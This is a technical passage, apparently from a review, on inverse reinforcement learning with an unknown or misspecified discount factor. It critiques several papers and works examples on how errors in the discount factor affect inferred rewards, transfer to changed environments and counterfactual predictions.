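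When rewards are known, researchers can use behaviour to infer beliefs instead of patience. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it to infer what servers believed about their chances. In the coffee example, one choice isn't enough to infer both the discount factor and the believed probability, because the person's behaviour depends only on their product. Comparing three pots with different delays would still give the right γ, as long as the person is equally pessimistic about all of them.

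### One demonstrator in two environments

If the same person acts in two environments with the same reward, the learner has an exclusion restriction for every state and action. Cao and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to a constant when the transition probabilities differ enough. Like their result for two demonstrators with different discount factors, this proof assumes known discount factors.

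The equations behind the result can also test a guess. Let π₁ and π₂ be the person's policies in the two environments, and E₁ and E₂ the corresponding averages over next states. The reward inferred from each policy must be the same:

α log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ̂E₁[v₁(s')] = α log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ̂E₂[v₂(s')].

This has to hold for every state and action. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 equations for the 20 unknown values in v₁ and v₂. They have a solution at the true γ but usually not at a wrong γ̂, unless the two environments are so similar that many of the equations repeat each other. A real dataset gives only estimates of the policies, so even the true γ won't fit exactly, and the learner has to look for the γ that fits best.

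An approaching deadline can provide similar information without a second environment. Suppose an employer offers a course once to workers of different ages, who all dislike it equally. Those close to retirement have fewer years to benefit from it, so comparing acceptance rates across ages can reveal how workers discount those years. This inference fails if older workers find the course more tiring or enjoy the work less.

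### Several experts with different horizons

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. One of their motivating cases is intensive care, where some doctors take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a lower discount factor. But the doctors might also weigh the risks differently. The method's starting assumption would then be false, because it attributes every difference in behaviour to patience.

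In their simplest test, an agent can try to go straight to a final state with a reward of 10, or go through a state with a reward of 6 or 7 first. These attempts succeed 95, 90 and 60 percent of the time, respectively, and the agent stays where it was after a failure. Going straight to the final state is optimal for γ below 0.43, the route through the 6 is optimal between 0.43 and 0.88, and the route through the 7 is optimal above 0.88. So even a learner given the rewards could only narrow each noiseless expert's discount factor to one of these ranges.

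Yao and colleagues first tried a direct extension of Ng and Russell's method, choosing the reward and the discount factors together to make each expert's actions beat the alternatives by as much as possible. The learner assigned discount factors of 0, 1 and 1 to the three experts and gave both intermediate states a reward of zero. At γ̂ = 1, delay does not reduce the value of a reward, so every route that eventually reaches the final state is equally good. The learned values fit the different behaviour of the last two experts only because they make both experts indifferent between these routes.

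Their improved method rules this out. For each set of discount factors, it first finds the states in which a reward could make one expert's action strictly better than another's. It then maximises the smallest of these advantages, with a penalty on large rewards. A separate search tries different discount factors. The method estimated discount factors of 0, 0.35 and 1, and rewards of 8.8 and 10 for the intermediate states instead of 6 and 7. The order of the experts is right, but the middle estimate is too low, because that expert's true discount factor is between 0.43 and 0.88. The inflated intermediate rewards compensate for this error.

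Yao and colleagues also developed a method for MCE experts. They show that maximising a discounted likelihood, a common approach, can fail when the discount factors are unknown. This likelihood sums the log-probabilities of the experts' actions, each weighted by γ̂ᵗ. The log-probabilities are negative, so lowering γ̂ raises the sum simply by giving later actions less weight. The likelihoods that Rawat and Rust describe for economic models weight every observed choice equally, which avoids this flaw.

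Yao and colleagues look for discount factors at which a single reward reproduces all the experts' policies. With K experts, this gives K × |A| × |S| equations for (K + 1) × |S| unknowns, which are the rewards and each expert's values. Each additional expert adds more equations than unknowns if there is more than one action.

The number of experts made a large difference in their tests. With two experts in the simplest environment, every pair of different discount factors they tried had some reward that fitted the experts' behaviour. About 40 percent of these rewards did badly in new environments, with a normalised loss above 0.5. With three experts, they tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01 in three environments, and only the true values allowed an exact fit.

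The second finding is weaker than it looks because other exact solutions could lie between the points of the grid, as they do in the simplest environment. Suppose that α = 1 and that the agent stays in the final state and keeps collecting its reward. Three experts with discount factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95 and a reward of 0 for remaining in the first state behave exactly like three experts with discount factors of about 0.175, 0.376 and 0.829 and a reward of −0.2 for remaining there. A failed attempt keeps the agent in the low-reward first state and delays the final reward, so a change in the first state's reward can offset a change in the discount factor. More experts of the same kind wouldn't help, since the same change in the reward would offset a suitable change in each expert's discount factor.

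The noisy method's own estimates were often far from the truth:

| Environment | True discount factors | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Three routes to a final state | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 |
| A small reward nearby or a large one far away | 0 or 0.1, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 |
| A path along a cliff | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 |

(The paper gives two different values for the lowest discount factor in the second environment.) The estimates are in the right order in every case, but most are too high and none is too low. This is probably because the method matches the experts' behaviour only to within a tolerance and, among the discount factors that meet it, picks those with the highest total discounted entropy, which increases with γ̂.

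Yao and colleagues then tested the learned rewards in 100 random variations of each environment. In five of the six combinations of method and environment, the average loss was at most 4 percent of the best possible value. The exception was the noisy method, which lost 21 percent in the simplest environment, about as much as the naive method that had made two experts indifferent. So a learner can get the discount factors wrong and still infer a fairly useful reward, but the tests used small environments and simulated experts who actually shared a reward.

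Yao and colleagues prove when a reward exists, and when it is unique, for a given set of discount factors. Their evidence that the discount factors themselves can be found comes from the grid search, and they leave the conditions for identifying the reward to future work. Rawat and Rust therefore overstate this result when they write that it shows both the rewards and the discount factors can be identified from experts with different horizons.

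### Estimating the reward and γ from one demonstrator

In *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Giwa and Lee (2021) try to estimate both the reward and the discount factor from a single demonstrator. They assume that the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total discounted reward, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state. The learner starts with random weights and a random γ̂, and repeatedly adjusts both to make the observed paths more probable. A penalty keeps γ̂ between 0 and 1.

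Restricting each state to a fixed reward could make it possible to learn the discount factor from behaviour. In the earlier example of someone walking towards a reward, the log-odds of carrying on are 9 one step away and 7.29 three steps away. If there are no other rewards, γ² must be 7.29/9, so γ is 0.9. The learner needs to see the same reward at different distances. If the reward is always ten steps away, a reward of 10 with γ = 0.9 has the same present value as a reward of 32.5 with γ = 0.8.

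Giwa and Lee tested the method on simulated demonstrators in three environments:

- In a 5 × 5 gridworld, the estimates were generally within 0.03 of the true value, and within 0.02 when few states had a reward. In one test with a true value of 0.8, the estimate was 0.79 from 150 sampled paths and 0.80 from 240.
- In Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the method recovered discount factors of 0.55 and 0.95 to two decimal places.
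- In Object World, a grid of 121 cells whose rewards depend on nearby coloured objects, the estimates were within 0.02. The inferred rewards were most accurate where the true rewards were not negative.

This precision is hard to explain. The demonstrators followed optimal policies, and an optimal policy typically stays the same over a range of discount factors. In a grid with a single reward and no costs, for instance, the best route may be the same for every γ above zero. Demonstrators with γ = 0.75 and γ = 0.80 could then produce identical data, so no method could tell them apart from their behaviour. An estimate more precise than that range must depend partly on the learner's model or starting point. Giwa and Lee report only a few of their trials, so it is hard to check how much either mattered.

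They also acknowledge that different combinations of weights and discount factors can have the same likelihood. They argue that sparse rewards remove this ambiguity, so the estimates converge on the true values as the data grow. But sparsity can't remove it when the demonstrators behave identically.

Giwa and Lee's evidence that a wrong γ̂ changes the inferred reward is limited too. In their five-state example, the demonstrator had a discount factor of 0.35 and the learner assumed 0.9. The learner inferred a reward of 0.5 for a state whose true reward was −8, and 5 for a state whose true reward was 0. The inferred rewards also led to a different first move. However, Giwa and Lee don't show what the same learner would have inferred with the correct γ̂, so some of the error may have come from the method. They also say that rewards learned with Ng and Russell's method varied significantly as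 they changed γ̂, but they give no figures.

### Can a learner discover the whole behavioural model?

All these methods estimate one number and assume the rest of the behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot infer both the reward and the whole behavioural model, including any biases, without further assumptions, even if it knows what the person would do in every situation.

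Their argument splits behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward into a policy. The coffee drinker's behaviour fits at least three such pairs:

- The person has the reward in the example and chooses well, with some noise.
- The person has the opposite reward and chooses badly. They dislike coffee, and the actions they take most often are the ones that are worst for them.
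- The person has no preferences at all, and the planner simply lists what they do in each situation.

More data can't rule out the second explanation, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged in every environment. The exclusion restrictions that identify γ don't help either, because they assume that people are drawn to what they value, which is itself in question.

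Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the reversed pair is hardly more complicated than the original, since it adds only two minus signs. Explanations in which the person is perfectly rational or has no preferences can be simpler than the true one, because they don't include any biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, such as which kinds of behaviour count as mistakes, and that it can't get these from observing behaviour.

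How much this result matters in practice depends on how much the analyst is willing to assume. Few people would object to ruling out a planner that always chooses the worst option. Separating impatience from a real preference for early rewards is harder, because both are plausible and can explain the same choices.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases of simulated demonstrators in gridworlds, including myopia and both naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounting. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, then used it to infer rewards. To separate the planner from the reward, they either gave the learner some tasks with known rewards or started by assuming that the demonstrator was close to optimal.

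Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could lead to better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the loss from replacing an exact planner with it outweighed the gain from learning the bias. They suggested a compromise between learning everything from data and assuming a specific bias. Estimating γ or k within a fixed type of model is one way to do this.

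The problem remains open in 2026. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who do not optimise perfectly, or on telling whether their poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from mistaken beliefs.

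## For which uses of the inferred reward does a wrong discount factor matter?

An analyst who can't find out the demonstrator's γ may still be able to use the inferred reward. A wrong γ̂ does no harm if the analyst uses the reward only to copy the demonstrator's behaviour in the same environment, and it can even help when there are few demonstrations. It is more dangerous when the environment changes, and most dangerous when the analyst treats the reward as a description of what someone wants.

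### Copying behaviour in the same environment

An MCE learner accepts any reward of the form R̂(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ̂E[v(s')]. A planner that maximises any of these rewards with the same γ̂, α and dynamics reproduces the demonstrator's policy.

The planner uses the same wrong discount factor that the learner corrected for, so the two errors cancel. In the coffee example, the false reward of 3.6 for putting the pot on exactly offsets the low value of the later coffee under γ̂ = 0.5. The errors cancel in every state, so the copy is also exact when the planner starts from a new state.

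The planner must use the same behavioural model as the learner. Designers often want to copy a person's goals but not their mistakes, so they use a noiseless planner, which always takes the best action. This is still safe under the Boltzmann-rational model, because the action with the highest inferred Q-value is the demonstrator's most frequent action, but it isn't safe under the MCE model. Suppose an MCE demonstrator with γ = 0.9 and α = 1 can wait for a pot of coffee at the table or at the window. The pot is worth 8.1 to them and instant coffee is worth 8.2. With γ̂ = 0.9, a noiseless planner correctly makes instant. With γ̂ = 0.5, the inferred reward for putting the pot on is 3.88, which includes part of the value of having two places to wait. The planner then calculates the pot's value as 3.88 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.38, so it wrongly chooses the pot.

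The fit must also be exact, and limits on the reward can prevent that. If the learner allows no reward for putting the pot on, an exact fit at γ̂ = 0.5 requires an average reward of 16.2 for the waiting step. If the learner also caps every reward at 10, it can value the pot at 5 at most, against 6 for instant coffee. The copy then puts the pot on only 27 percent of the time.

### Copying from a few demonstrations

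With few demonstrations, the learner has to guess what the demonstrator would do in states it never saw. Xu and colleagues find that a γ̂ below the true value often leads to better guesses. They consider a noiseless expert and measure the learner's loss as the largest shortfall, over all states, between the value of the expert's policy and the value of the learned one, both judged by the true reward and the true γ. Their main theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, N observed choices give a loss of at most

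[2R_max / (1 − γ̂)²] × √( ln(|S| |Π_γ̂| / δ) / 2N ) + R_max (γ − γ̂) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ̂)],

where R_max is the largest possible reward and |Π_γ̂| is the number of different policies that the learner could end up with at γ̂.

The first term, which covers errors in the reward due to scarce data, grows with γ̂. The second term, which covers the loss from planning with too short a horizon, falls to zero as γ̂ rises to γ. The sum can therefore be smallest at some γ̂ below γ.

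One reason the first term grows is that a mistake in the reward affects a patient planner's decisions from farther away. Suppose scarce data lead the learner to place a false reward of 10 on a map where the true rewards are 1. From ten steps away, the false reward is worth 9.0 at γ̂ = 0.99, more than any true reward, so the planner heads for it from most of the map. At γ̂ = 0.5 it is worth only 0.01, and any true reward within six steps outweighs it. However, the lower discount factor also reduces the value of distant true rewards.

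The other reason is the number of available policies, |Π_γ̂|, which Xu and colleagues prove never falls as γ̂ rises. It is 1 at γ̂ = 0, and in an environment they construct it reaches at least |S| × (|A| − 1)^(|S| − 1) as γ̂ approaches 1. For 100 states and nine actions, that is about 10⁹¹. A learner that can choose among so many policies can overfit, matching a handful of observations by accident and being wrong everywhere else.

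This count holds only if the analyst fixes in advance which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. At γ̂ = 0 the planner must then take those actions, which leaves one policy. A learner that can give any action any reward can produce every policy at γ̂ = 0, so a shorter horizon doesn't simplify its task. A short horizon therefore limits overfitting only if the rewards are also restricted, for example by a cap on their size or a formula with few parameters.

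The bound is also too loose to help choose γ̂. The smallest environment that Xu and colleagues tested has 100 states, a true γ of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, so no policy can lose more than 100. With 100 observations and δ = 0.05, the bound is at least 99 for every γ̂, even if |Π_γ̂| is 1. Much of this comes from the second term, which measures what a planner would lose by applying γ̂ to the *true* reward. The learner applies γ̂ to a reward that it also fitted with γ̂, so the errors partly cancel. With complete data, the learner copies the expert's policy perfectly and loses nothing, but the second term is still 98 at γ̂ = 0.5.

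The proof also has gaps. One step shows that a reward close to the true one fits the estimated policy for *some* discount factor, but the theorem requires this for every γ̂. The stronger claim is false for a noiseless coffee drinker, because a learner with γ̂ = 0.5 rules out the true reward however much data it has. The derivation in Xu and colleagues' appendix also gives a first term that grows with √N, whereas in the theorem that term shrinks with √N.

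The case for a shorter horizon therefore rests on the experiments. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of grid, with nine actions per cell and a 10 percent chance of a random move:

| Environment | Cells | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 at each of 4 random goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 at each of 6 random goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | 3 or 1 at each of 10 objects, depending on its outer colour |
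| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | 1, −1 or 0, depending on the colours of nearby objects |

The experiments used a version of Ng and Russell's method, without the penalty on absolute rewards, and a maximum-entropy method that uses a fixed number of steps instead of a discount factor. The experts had a γ of 0.99 for the first method and a horizon of 20 steps for the second. The score was the number of cells in which the learned policy's action differed from the expert's.

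The learner chose γ̂ by *cross-validation*. It set aside a fifth of the observed choices, fitted a reward to the rest at each of 20 random values of γ̂ between 0 and 0.99, and kept the value that best predicted the choices set aside. Xu and colleagues repeated this in ten random environments of each kind.

For both methods and every amount of data, the best horizon was shorter than the true one. With limited data, the number of errors first fell as γ̂ rose and then climbed steeply. Choosing γ̂ by cross-validation worked almost as well as choosing it with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and clearly better than using the true γ. The best γ̂ was high when data were very scarce, fell sharply as data increased, and then rose again. Xu and colleagues explain the high initial value by extrapolation, since a learner with a high γ̂ can use one observed choice to predict what the expert would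 do in neighbouring cells.

The evidence is weaker for the second method, maximum entropy, than for the first. In the maximum-entropy experiments, Xu and colleagues collected new demonstrations for each horizon but kept the total number of steps the same. A learner with a horizon of 5 therefore got four times as many demonstrations, each from a random starting cell, as one with a horizon of 20. It may have done better partly because its demonstrations covered more of the map.

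These results don't show that a shorter horizon leads to a more accurate reward, because Xu and colleagues never compare the inferred reward with the true one. A coffee learner with γ̂ = 0 would score perfectly by their measure while inferring that the person values putting the pot on at 8.1. When data were plentiful, the version of Ng and Russell's method made few errors even at very low γ̂. Xu and colleagues say this is because the method matches the expert one step at a time, which doesn't require knowing what the expert is trying to reach. The maximum-entropy method couldn't do this, because its rewards had to be a weighted sum of a few features of each cell.

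For the same reason, a γ̂ chosen by cross-validation is not an estimate of the demonstrator's patience. The experts in these tests had a γ of 0.99, and cross-validation worked well because it chose a different value.

### Using the reward in a changed environment

Once the environment changes, the two errors no longer cancel. A learner that keeps the demonstrator's value function V has added (γ − γ̂)E[V(s')] to each reward, and this term contains the values of the old environment. If the change affects only what happens after the next step, the learner's error in valuing an action is

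(γ − γ̂) × ( E_old[V(s')] − E_new[V_new(s')] ),

where V_new is the demonstrator's value function in the new environment. The harm is proportional to both the error in the discount factor and the change in what the action leads to.

Suppose the coffee pot gets old and boils over half the time instead of one time in ten. The waiting step is now worth 5 on average instead of 9, so the pot is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the person should switch to instant coffee, which is worth 6. A learner with γ̂ = 0.5 still uses the reward of 3.6 that it inferred for putting the pot on before the pot got old. It values the pot at 3.6 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.1, so it keeps using the pot. This is too high by 6.1 − 4.5 = 1.6, which matches the formula's 0.4 × (9 − 5).

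A learner with a different selection rule fails in different cases. The table compares this learner with one that allows no reward for putting the pot on and therefore infers a reward of 18 for filter coffee instead of 10. Both learners assumed γ̂ = 0.5, and instant coffee is worth 6 throughout.

| Change | True value of the pot | Learner that keeps V | Learner that allows no reward for the pot |
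|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Pot boils over half the time | 4.5 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Coffee takes two steps instead of one | 7.29 | 5.85 | 4.05 |
| Pot boils over half the time, and the planner switches to 0.9 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The second learner handles the worn-out pot correctly, because the delay hasn't changed and its inflated reward still offsets its low γ̂. It does worse than the first learner when the delay changes. Both learners then recommend instant coffee, although the person would still prefer the pot.

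In the last row, switching only the planner to the true γ after the reward has been learned makes matters worse, because the reward already contains an adjustment for the old value. Anyone who changes γ̂ has to fit the reward again.

A correct γ̂ doesn't make transfer safe in general. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate show that none of the three standard models, even when free of error, guarantees that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies under new dynamics. The only change they find harmless for every reward is a change in where the agent starts.

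Some pairs of rewards do rank policies the same way under all dynamics. In Skalse and Abate's example, one reward gives 1 if a certain action leaves the agent where it is and 0.5 if it moves the agent to a second state. The other reward swaps the two numbers, and both give zero for everything else. The rankings agree because only that one action earns any reward. An analyst who has good reason to think the true reward is this simple can therefore expect the inferred reward to transfer better than the general result suggests.

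### Predicting how people respond to a reform

Economists often infer rewards to predict what people would do under a new tax, subsidy or rule, a prediction they call a *counterfactual*. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues point out in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (2021) that behaviour can determine a counterfactual without determining the reward, because all the rewards that fit the behaviour may lead to the same prediction. Their framework covers, among other things, changes to people's options and changes to rewards that go beyond adding a fixed amount. In an earlier version of the paper, they give necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting both behaviour and welfare, and describe these conditions as simple to check.

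The simplest case is a reform that adds a known amount Δ(s, a) to the reward of each action and leaves the dynamics alone. All the rewards that fit an MCE policy at γ̂ differ only by potential shaping with γ̂. Adding the same Δ to each of them preserves that difference, so they all predict the same behaviour. The analyst can therefore use the most convenient one, α log π(a | s). With α = 1, the predicted policy is

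π_new(a | s) = π(a | s) × exp( Δ(s, a) + γ̂E[W(s')] − W(s) ),

where W(s) = log Σ_b π(b | s) exp( Δ(s, b) + γ̂E[W(s')] ).

W(s) is the amount by which the reform improves the person's prospects in state s. The prediction uses the old policy, the reform and the dynamics, and needs no assumption about which action has zero reward. Removing an option also fits this formula, with Δ set to minus infinity. A reform that doubles the reward of one action does not fit, because it would also double the shaping term for that action. A change in the dynamics does not fit either.

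A prediction that is the same for every reward that fits the data can still depend on γ̂. Suppose a maximum causal entropy (MCE) coffee drinker waits at the table half the time and at the window half the time, and someone blocks the window. The log-odds of putting the pot on fall by γ log 2, or 0.62 if γ = 0.9. A learner that assumes γ̂ = 0.5 predicts a fall of only 0.35, whichever of the fitting rewards it uses.

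How much γ̂ matters depends on when the reform takes effect. The table uses the training course example again, in which half of the untrained people take the course each year and the true γ is 0.9. Each figure is the predicted share of untrained people who take the course in the first year after a reform.

| Reform | γ̂ = 0.5 | γ̂ = 0.8 | γ̂ = 0.9 (correct) | γ̂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 1 for taking the course, this year only | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
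| The same subsidy, made permanent | 65% | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| Permanent pay rise of 0.5 per year of work | 57% | 64% | 66% | 67% |
| Harder exam, which only half the students pass | 34% | 11% | 1.5% | 0.02% |

The one-year subsidy has the same predicted effect at every γ̂, because W is zero from the next year on. A permanent subsidy raises enrolment less in the first year than the one-year subsidy does, since people can wait and claim it later, and patient people mind waiting least. For both permanent reforms, a moderate error in γ̂ changes the prediction by only a few percentage points.

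The harder exam changes the dynamics, so the prediction also depends on the selection rule. The figures in the last row assume that doing nothing has a reward of zero. A learner that used log π(a | s) as the reward would predict no effect, because that reward gives the trained and untrained states the same value. It would wrongly predict 50 percent at every γ̂.

Reforms often combine these cases. According to Rawat and Rust, the Danish study of car owners found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Buyers pay the car tax at purchase, while the petrol costs and the benefits of driving come over many years, so γ̂ affects how buyers weigh the tax against these later costs and benefits. To calculate Δ, the analysts must also know how many units of reward a given sum of money is worth.

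Counterfactuals may also concern how well off people would be. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that using α log π(a | s) as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, even though it is usually far from the true reward. The two rewards differ by shaping, which shifts the values of both policies equally. They warn that this result holds only for the demonstrator's own discount factor and dynamics.

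In the training example, taking the course and then always working is worth 5.3 more than doing nothing forever, at the true γ of 0.9. A learner that assumes γ̂ calculates this difference as 0.588 × γ̂/(1 − γ̂), which is 2.4 for γ̂ = 0.8 and 11.2 for γ̂ = 0.95. The difference is positive for every γ̂ above zero, so an analyst who doesn't know γ can conclude that the course is worthwhile for a person who always works afterwards. However, they can't say how much it is worth, and so can't tell whether it justifies a given cost to the taxpayer.

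### Finding out what someone wants

The most demanding use is to read the inferred reward literally, as a description of what a person likes and dislikes. Planning with γ̂ can offset an error in the reward, but nothing offsets the error when a reader looks up the reward of a single action.

Some preferences are nevertheless safe to read off. If actions a and b in the same state lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, the terms with v and γ̂ are equal for both, and subtracting one inferred reward from the other leaves

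R̂(s, a) − R̂(s, b) = α log [ π(a | s) / π(b | s) ].

This difference doesn't depend on γ̂ or on the selection rule. If a person waits at the window twice as often as at the table, their reward for waiting at the window is higher by α log 2, however patient they are. For the same reason, the inferred reward for a year's work was 2.2 at every γ̂.

A wrong discount factor can distort comparisons between actions with different consequences. An employer who wanted to fully compensate people for taking the training course would offer the equivalent of about three years' work if the learner assumed γ̂ = 0.8, and about fourteen years' if it assumed γ̂ = 0.95. Both figures also assume that doing nothing is equally pleasant for trained and untrained people, which can't be confirmed from their behaviour.

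The errors tend to be largest for actions that people take mainly for their later effects, such as studying, saving, exercising or seeing a doctor. These are also the actions that an outsider would most like to understand. Most of their observed appeal comes from future value, so γ̂ determines how much enjoyment or dislike of the action itself the learner wrongly infers.

### Refitting over a range of discount factors

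An analyst who can't determine γ can still find out which conclusions depend on it:

1. Choose a range for γ̂ from outside evidence, before looking at the results, since the fit won't narrow it down.
2. Fit the reward again at several values across the range, with the same selection rule each time.
3. Carry each reward through to the final conclusion, with the same γ̂ for planning as for fitting.
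4. Report the conclusions that hold throughout, and give the full range for the rest.

Repeating the inference with several values of γ̂ takes little extra work for the noisy models. The estimates of the policy and the dynamics don't depend on γ̂, so with a reference action the analyst only has to solve one more set of linear equations for each value. It makes sense to choose the values by 1/(1 − γ̂), roughly the number of steps the demonstrator looks ahead, because equal steps in γ̂ leave large gaps in that number when γ̂ is near 1. For example, the values 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.975 correspond to 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps.

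Suppose the analyst in the training example considers any γ̂ from 0.8 to 0.95 plausible. They could report that people prefer working to doing nothing by 2.2 and dislike the course, and that a one-year subsidy of 1 would raise enrolment from 50 to 73 percent. They could also report that the pay rise would increase enrolment to between 64 and 67 percent. They could say only that the harder exam would reduce enrolment to 11 percent or less, and they would have to report the disutility of the course as a range from 6.4 to 30.6.

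The analyst needs to check several values of γ̂ within the range, not only its ends. The difference in appeal between the ordinary coffee pot and the slow one is 9γ(1 − γ), which is 0.81 at both γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 but 2.25 at γ = 0.5. Under the optimality model, the inferred reward can also jump at particular values of γ̂.

Economists have more formal versions of this check. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) studies how counterfactuals depend on a model's assumptions, and notes in a dynamic discrete choice example that the analyst could treat the discount factor as another unknown parameter. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues derive the tightest bounds on an outcome when several models fit the same behaviour. If the outcome is a single number, such as an average effect on welfare, the values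 consistent with the data form an interval, and the analyst can compute its two ends directly.

Limited data add a second source of uncertainty. The estimators of van der Laan and colleagues provide a confidence interval for an outcome at a given discount factor, without restricting the reward to a simple formula. An analyst can compute one interval for each γ̂ and report a range that covers all of them. If the true γ is among the values tried and the rest of the model is correct, this range will contain the outcome's true value at least as often as the interval at the true γ.

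Refitting with different values of γ̂ can't reveal whether the rest of the model is correct. For example, every value of γ̂ leads to the prediction that a harder exam would have no effect, but this prediction is wrong because of the selection rule. An analyst should therefore repeat the refitting with at least one other plausible selection rule, and with a hyperbolic model if people in the data seem to change their minds as rewards come closer.
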